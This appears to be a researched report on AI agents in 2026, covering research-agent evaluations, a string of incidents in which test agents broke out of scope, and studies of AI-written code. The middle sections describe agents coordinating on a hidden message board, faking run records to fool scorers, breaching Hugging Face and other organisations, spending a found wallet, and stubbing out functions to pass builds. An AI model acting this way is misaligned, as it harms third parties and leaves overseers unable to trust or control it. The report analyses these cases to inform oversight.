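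Both findings can be true if the bar is set at acceptable work and a useful evaluation has to be better than that. In that case, the models have improved noticeably but still do not produce designs that METR's researchers could use. This is weaker evidence than a rise in an automatic score because it depends on the opinions of one organisation's staff, although they are well placed to judge because they design evaluations for a living.

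In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result depends on whose scores count as correct, which is harder to settle than whether a program runs. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI's researchers have similar complaints about their own agents. The Rundown AI reports that those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". TechRadar reports that agents still have difficulty planning experiments. One researcher thought that people were still better at recognising which ideas deserve attention but had "no confidence" that this would last. These are the opinions of people who use the agents every day but may have reasons to think well of their own judgment.

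### Answering an unpublished research question

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They describe the set-up in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write out the main research question of each, then gave these questions to AI agents, along with thousands of dollars' worth of credits for using AI models. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers.

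The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Writing and running the code was evidently not the main obstacle. A researcher with an open question also has to choose which hypotheses to test and recognise when to abandon an approach, and a working program does not show that those choices were good.

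Two papers are a very small sample. The judges had already answered the questions their own way, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Both models are older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result may understate what the best agents can do now. The study is still a more direct test of independent research than most benchmarks, because nobody broke the project into smaller tasks for the agents.

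### A race to train a small model

In another experiment, METR tested how much agents gain from a larger budget on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People have already worked on this problem intensively, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps since May 2024.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better value below that budget, and humans are above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

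Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

This kind of false success becomes more likely the longer an agent keeps trying. Suppose the measured training time varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5%. An agent that tries 100 useless changes and keeps the fastest result will, on average, appear to have cut training time by about 1.25%. The agent or someone else has to repeat the measurement to find out that nothing has improved.

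Persistence was also a large part of the human record. The volunteers told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. But they also came up with new ideas good enough to make up for the failures, which the agents mostly failed to do. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he found many of them unoriginal. He praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5.

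## Autonomy and the unauthorised actions of 2026

The agents in METR's speedrun that ran out of good ideas only wasted money. In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI also got stuck, and hundreds of them went on to break into another company, Hugging Face. The harm a persistent agent can do depends on three things that a time horizon doesn't measure: what the agent can reach, whether it keeps to the limits people set, and how soon somebody stops it.

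### Goals, approvals and the power to stop

Autonomy combines several things that can vary separately, including who sets the goal, who approves each action, and who can stop the system before it does damage.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a copy of a large program, asks it to translate the code into another programming language and goes home. The agent works for ten hours, and nobody approves its individual edits. The developer set the goal and could stop the run, but she is asleep. The agent has a lot of freedom over its actions but almost none over its goal. If it can access only the copy, the worst likely result is ten hours of useless work.

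Another developer has told his agent to ask before every command, but he clicks "approve" each time without reading. His agent has almost no autonomy on paper but as much in practice as the overnight agent. It may also be more dangerous, because a user who believes he is checking everything may connect it to his live systems. If an agent makes 300 requests in a day and each takes 30 seconds to understand, a careful user will spend two and a half hours on approvals.

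Suppose an agent has to fill in a spreadsheet, can't open a file it needs, and gets in with a password it finds online. The user set the original goal, but the agent added the goal of getting into the protected file. No one approved that step, and no one can stop it without first noticing it. The episode might last two minutes. People gave the other two agents their freedom, through trust or inattention, but this agent expanded its own freedom without being given it.

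Data on how often people step in are therefore hard to interpret. At OpenAI, people stepped in during more than half of the longer research tasks that agents completed successfully. An agent that runs for hours without correction may be doing well, or its user may not be watching. A better test of human control is how long an agent can do something forbidden before a person stops it, and the incidents of 2026 give some figures for this.

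### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI gives its account of the breach in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an independent research firm. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

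The unauthorised actions began in May, during tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the same service, asking other agents to upload the file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

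OpenAI had several chances to step in. An internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents overloaded the service on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the problem did not realise that the board had existed or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July.

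The test behind the breach was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. The instructions clearly limited agents to the intended flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

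Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board by asking for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 had used the board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from those 198 unsolved tasks, so a task in that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it.

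The agents apparently aimed to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to trick the scorer or tamper with it. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

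One agent with a large budget took over the research notes of the board's founding agent and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with nearly exhausted budgets for experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' scores. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because agents hoped private data there would reveal how the scorer operated. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent took data from the company's production systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all.

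The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also used a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and an account at another firm as bases for the attack.

Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. By 20 July it had begun shutting down the test and had linked its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. OpenAI says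 none of its customers' data was affected.

Many agents wrote that the attack was beyond what they had been asked to do. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. A few behaved better. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person and found at most six, none of which did so.

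The agents worked much harder to deceive the scorer than to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents sampled were clearly interested in altering the record of their runs. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked results, where the record shows one command but the agent had arranged for something else to happen. All the fakes that the investigators noticed were small tests. Agents rarely hid things from people, and the examples were fairly weak, such as a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with a dull, misleading description. But a false record can mislead a human investigator whatever its purpose, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler fakes.

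The investigators' findings about motives are less certain than their counts of messages. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Sol classified 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, labelling 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI also limited the inquiry mostly to 7 to 13 July, and excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

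OpenAI has since stopped using the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as Sol with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It had such monitors in July but was not running them on this test.

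### Other unauthorised actions

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the tests.

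The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents acted outside the test's scope in ten runs. In the worst of these, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

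More cases emerged in October. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them as critical, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Financiarul's Romanian-language article *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes all four, which date from June, and a further incident on 6 October. Anthropic disclosed another set of cases on 9 October, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026).

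| Case | Instructions | Conditions | What the agent did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's tests | Find a hidden flag in a made-up company's systems | Told it was a simulation without internet; internet open by mistake; misuse filters off | Attacked a real company with the same name, and continued after recognising it as real | Credentials and several hundred rows of data exposed |
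| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's tests | Find a hidden flag | As above | Published a malicious software package | Ran on 15 real systems; agent used a security firm's stolen credentials |
| Unreleased Claude model, Anthropic's tests | Find a hidden flag | As above | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising it was real | One application compromised |
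| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's tests | Solve a security challenge; no ban on deceiving people | Internet open on purpose; misuse filters off; some prompts faulty | 19 actions, including false identities and malicious code | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol family, OpenAI, June | Complete a task that required a purchase | Test; no wallet supplied | Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found | Owner's money spent without consent |
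| OpenAI agent, June (critical) | Look for public information | Test | Entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, and kept access after the changes were reversed | 147,451 rows of non-public data taken |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, June (critical) | Produce answers for another AI model to mark | Government website had refused its request | Got round the block and downloaded data on hospital beds | 24 years of data taken without permission |
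| OpenAI agent, June | Complete a task without using the web | Supposedly isolated environment | Used outside services, and continued after finishing the task | Isolation broken |
| OpenAI checking model, 6 October | Check the results of an evaluation | Automatic marking | Tried to upload fraudulent reports | An attempt only |
| Anthropic's agents, disclosed 9 October | Not to submit a particular federal form | Agents could reach real police and government websites | Submitted the form, sent police a false murder tip, and exploited a flaw in a state website | False report to police; data taken without payment |

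AISI reported an unauthorised action in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. The true difference between the models could be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

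Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because the rate is presumably higher among runs with a broken or unreachable target. In two of the three incidents, Claude looked elsewhere because it had trouble reaching its assigned target.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens outside the laboratories. Cross cites a survey by Salt Security in which 49.8% of organisations confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure includes suspicions, which are weak evidence, and it comes from a security company, which benefits from finding a problem. Manifold Security, another security company, lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the reports fully disclosed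 the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, so outsiders often can't tell whether a better model or better access controls would have prevented the incident.

### How long agents acted before anyone stopped them

AISI isolated its machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the first message on the new board and the alert that ended the test. OpenAI's agent used the cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, but the company did not find out until September. Anthropic did not discover its earliest incident, which happened in April, until late July.

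In most of these cases people could stop the agent immediately, and did so soon after they understood what was happening. The exception was OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using a message board and let the test continue. The main weakness was that nobody was watching the runs closely. AISI's alarm came from general network monitoring, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

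A faster response may not be enough against agents that move this quickly. A company that checked its agents' records every night could have missed all 13 hours in which OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

### Simulated attacks and self-replication

Real incidents are poor evidence of how often models misbehave, because each happened under different conditions. A simulation lets researchers give different models the same opportunity to misbehave without endangering anyone. On 28 September AISI reported the results of such a test on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked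 for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned scope.

These figures combine propensity and capability, because a model has to attempt an attack and then succeed at it:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

If both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would be almost exactly those reported. Astra would then be more skilled than Sol but no more inclined to go outside its scope. If the two were equally skilled, Astra would have had to attempt the attack more than four times as often as Sol. The difference may not matter to a potential victim, but developers need to know it to decide whether to work on the model's conduct or on its access.

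AISI's self-replication tests measure capability more directly. Success on simplified tasks had reached 60% by 2025. To copy itself outside a test, a model would need access to its own weights, computers powerful enough to run them, and probably some money and a few online accounts.

Agents in the 2026 incidents managed some of these steps in the real world. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its malicious package. It tried to get a phone number so it could sign up for one, but couldn't find money to pay for the number, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found money in somebody else's wallet. At OpenAI, agents using a different unreleased model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

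The agents did all of this to complete tasks they had been assigned. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of its three incidents, and AISI says that none of its agents tried to break out of their sandbox. The incidents make the 60% figure more worrying as a measure of ability, because agents can evidently perform related steps outside a simplified test, but they add no evidence that models are inclined to replicate.

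### Agents with their own aims, or careless tests

Some people read these incidents as early evidence of AI systems pursuing their own goals. Others blame the companies for telling systems to hack, removing the safeguards and failing to monitor what the systems did. Anthropic takes something close to the second view of its own cases, which it calls "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of its breach, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

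There is plenty of evidence of carelessness. OpenAI gave impossible tasks to a model it had trained to persist, and the company missed or dismissed warnings for weeks. Anthropic's prompts contained a false statement about the internet. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules.

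But a careless test does not fully explain why an agent takes a forbidden action when it can. OpenAI's instructions for ExploitGym ruled out everything except the intended flaw, and agents understood this well enough to spend days hiding that they had cheated. Some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. In several of OpenAI's cases, agents tried to get past limits on their access during tasks that did not involve hacking, such as filling in a spreadsheet or looking for public information.

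The strongest form of the claim that agents had aims of their own is also hard to sustain. Nearly everything they did was a means to a score or an answer that somebody had asked for. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents waited or reported the problem to the board. The closest they came to an independent aim was their willingness to help the group, sometimes to the detriment of their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its research model to work with other agents, and the company thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of such training.

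A more ordinary explanation lies in how companies train the models. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. Financiarul quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio making the same argument, that a scoring program that fails to spot cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely to recur. In the hospital case, the AI marker accepted some of the agent's answers and did not consistently flag how the agent got them. If this explanation is right, better sandboxes will contain the propensity but not remove it, because it comes from training.

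The cases differ in how much planning they involved. The ExploitGym agents planned well, in the sense that they did things early that would become useful only later. For example, some that were about to finish left scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had shut down. But their judgment was poor, because the whole project rested on a false belief about how OpenAI marked the test. Mythos 5's search for an email address required several steps that depended on one another, and in AISI's test it changed its approach when people challenged its code. Opus 4.7 needed much less planning because it got in through basic weaknesses, and the wallet case required hardly any.

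Anthropic's cases are ambiguous evidence of a propensity to take unauthorised actions. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, so attacking a realistic target was arguably part of its task. Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that the company was real, which is worse, although in two of its four runs it persuaded itself that the company must be part of the exercise. The unreleased model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

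The wallet and hospital data cases are better evidence, because in both the agent questioned whether it should act and then either found a reason to go ahead or carried on without one. In the wallet case, it reasoned that the money looked abandoned and that someone else might steal it anyway. Clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that never considered permission, but they may not be enough on their own for agents that did.

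Permissions also failed in different ways. Anthropic's agents had access that nobody meant to give them. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not tell them to leave real people alone, because the need for that instruction had not been clear. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found previously unknown flaws in its software. OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage by checking access more carefully, but only a stronger barrier or a better-behaved model would have stopped agents that could find new flaws.

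It is uncertain how far this applies to products that customers use. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but an effect this large is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered. It also shows that a developer can greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. Even with a hundredfold reduction, the expected number of incidents would be the same if customers gave agents a hundred times as many impossible tasks as OpenAI's testers did.

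## Writing software

Lawmakers who warn about AI that writes advanced code could mean two different dangers. One is faulty code in systems people depend on, such as a bank's payment software, where a mistake can cause unintended harm. The other is the ability to build harmful tools, such as programs that break into computers. If nothing else changed, better models would reduce the first danger and increase the second. But as models improve, people also tend to give them more work and may check less of it.

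### Fragments, faults and whole systems

An AI system could help with the calendar program from the earlier example at three levels. At the lowest, it completes a fragment. The developer decides what the code should do and where it belongs, then types the name of a leap-year function, and the model fills in the rest. At the next level, the system is given a defined fault, such as February 2000 having the wrong number of days, and has to find the cause and fix it without breaking anything else. At the highest level, it builds or rewrites the whole calendar program, and a bad early decision can affect every part.

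Commercial coding tools began by suggesting fragments of code. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022 as a form of autocomplete. Coding agents, which can take on whole tasks, spread in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that between 16% and 23% of 129,134 projects on GitHub had adopted them within months.

### SWE-bench and its audits

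The best-known test of fixing defined faults is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 problems from 12 public projects written in Python (*SWE-bench*, 2023). For each problem, the model gets a report of a fault or a request that people have since dealt with, along with the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. It solves the problem if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The model never sees these tests. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 45 of the problems (1.96%).

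Some SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published 500 problems that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026 but had risen only six points in six months.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. A model that solved every other problem in the benchmark and none of these 82 would have scored 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that limit.

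Models could also pass unfair tests by reproducing answers from the public code they were trained on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these problems, the model's chain of thought included a reference to later release notes that described the missing detail. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

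That recommendation lasted about five months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human-supervised AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, while others could pass an incomplete repair. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

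The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests, lucky guesses and memory could all have helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

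These scores are therefore a poor way to compare the best current models. The latest models have a time horizon of about a working week on METR's suite, which includes software tasks and is still in use, so it is hard to attribute most of the progress since 2023 to leaked answers.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, which runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. This was an unusually large test of work on a whole system, with 535,496 lines of Zig code. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used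 an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He then tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them. At one stage the copies had to fix about 16,000 errors that prevented the program from being built. They then worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed.

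Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and had to intervene. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted one another by running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. Later, Claude got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, which would have produced a program that built successfully but did not work. Each time, Sumner had the instructions changed.

The new version works well enough that Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, where the rewrite broke something that had worked before, and says his team has fixed them all. In one case, a line of Zig both updated a list of files and checked the result. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version released to users, so the update disappeared for them but not for developers running the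 test version.

Translation is easier than design because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun also had tests that make more than a million checks and work with either language. A company that wants a completely new payment system has neither advantage. The Bun rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The rewrite is strong evidence that agents can rewrite a very large program when they have a good guide, thorough tests and an expert to supervise them, but much weaker evidence that they can design one.

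### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines more ordinary work at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a shared program that colleagues can review before accepting. Most pull requests are closer to a defined repair or a single new feature than to a whole system. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

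Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026. However, developers chose when to start using AI, and estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

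Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The gains may therefore be smaller for the old software behind many critical systems.

Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. By the end, AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests.

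This is direct evidence for the worry, raised at the House hearing in June, that agents write software faster than people can check it. But the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not especially likely to need a quick repair. These measures would miss a security hole nobody had noticed yet, and the researchers had no data on outages or break-ins.

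### Why releases rise less than code

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same period might have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for users.

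| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people become the bottleneck. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A simplified version of one stage is

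Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent reviewing and finishing it, and Y is the output. All three start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the team's estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which means that code and human effort are poor substitutes. The equal weights are only for illustration. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

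Some of the extra code may also be of little value. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, which include Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attract almost no users. The apps might be poor, or people might need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, so the study probably misses part of AI's effect.

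The human bottleneck limits how much software a company can release, but it is also a safeguard because people can reject changes that need their approval. Companies can weaken this safeguard to move faster. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. If the number of releases starts to catch up with the amount of code written, agents may have become more reliable, or people may have stopped checking their work. The bottleneck offers much less protection against harmful tools because an attacker doesn't need a colleague's approval or any customers.

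### Security faults in AI-written code

Many laboratory tests of security use only fragments of code. The security company Veracode asks models to complete functions that can be written safely or unsafely, then scans the results for four kinds of flaw, according to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). One is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a login form and the program runs them. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate in the summer results, 68%, while six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%.

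Veracode chose tasks that invite these mistakes, so ordinary code probably has flaws less often. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Python files had the highest rates. Neither figure shows whether people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of AI-written code typically have no matched sample of human code.

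Studies of code from real projects do make the comparison, but their results conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests from five coding agents and from people. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed developers' sessions with coding agents and scanned the resulting commits. IBM cites a 2026 report by the security company GitGuardian on passwords and access keys that developers accidentally expose in code.

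| Source | Fault | AI-written or AI-assisted code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Password or key written into the code, all agents | 0.9% of pull requests | 2.2% |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | The same fault, Claude Code only | 3.3% of pull requests | 2.2% |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Code that could run an attacker's input as commands | 0.2% of pull requests | 0.8% |
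| *SWE-chat* | Any flaw the scanner detects, "vibe-coded" commits | 3.8 times the human rate | 1 |
| *SWE-chat* | The same flaws, commits written jointly with a person | About 1.2 times the human rate | 1 |
| GitGuardian, cited by IBM | Exposed passwords or keys, with Claude Code | More than twice the human rate | 1 |

"Vibe coding" means leaving nearly all the writing to an agent. The large difference between vibe-coded and joint commits in *SWE-chat* suggests that a person's involvement prevents many flaws, although people may also vibe-code different kinds of projects. Results also vary by product. Claude Code was worse than people at keeping passwords out of code, while the agents as a group were better. No single ratio can therefore describe "AI-written code" in general. Scanners also count suspicious patterns as flaws, many of which no attacker could exploit.

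### How dangerous faulty code is now

The number of faults depends on the amount of code as well as the fault rate. Suppose developers make 2.5 times as many pull requests, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, and agents write all of them. At the rates in the table, the share of pull requests containing a password would fall from 2.2% to 0.9%, but the number of such pull requests would stay about the same. If agents included passwords as often as people do, the number would be 2.5 times as high.

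Agents read a lot of existing code before they write any, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that they could multiply its flaws by copying them into new code. If so, using an agent on old code with many weaknesses would be risky, even for small repairs.

On the other hand, agents can make neglected repairs practical. Sumner moved Bun to Rust because Rust rejects many memory errors before a program runs, and such errors had caused many of Bun's crashes. He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. He says his team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI and would have kept fixing such bugs one at a time.

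Faulty AI-written code is a present danger in that detectable flaws are already entering real projects. The evidence does not show that these flaws have made software less safe overall, and none of the comparisons in the table measures actual harm. The familiar remedies of tests, scanners and careful review work on code whoever wrote it. The danger is greatest where a mistake would do serious harm, tests are weak and no person reads the changes. Using more AI reviewers will help, but two AI reviewers for every line of code and more than a million automatic checks missed 19 regressions in Bun.

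## Code as a means of attack

The engineers rewriting Bun knew quickly when code was wrong because a test failed. Attackers get similar feedback from whether a break-in works. Writing attack code also suits AI models better than writing most commercial software in that the code doesn't have to be tidy, easy to maintain or safe for customers, and may only need to work once.

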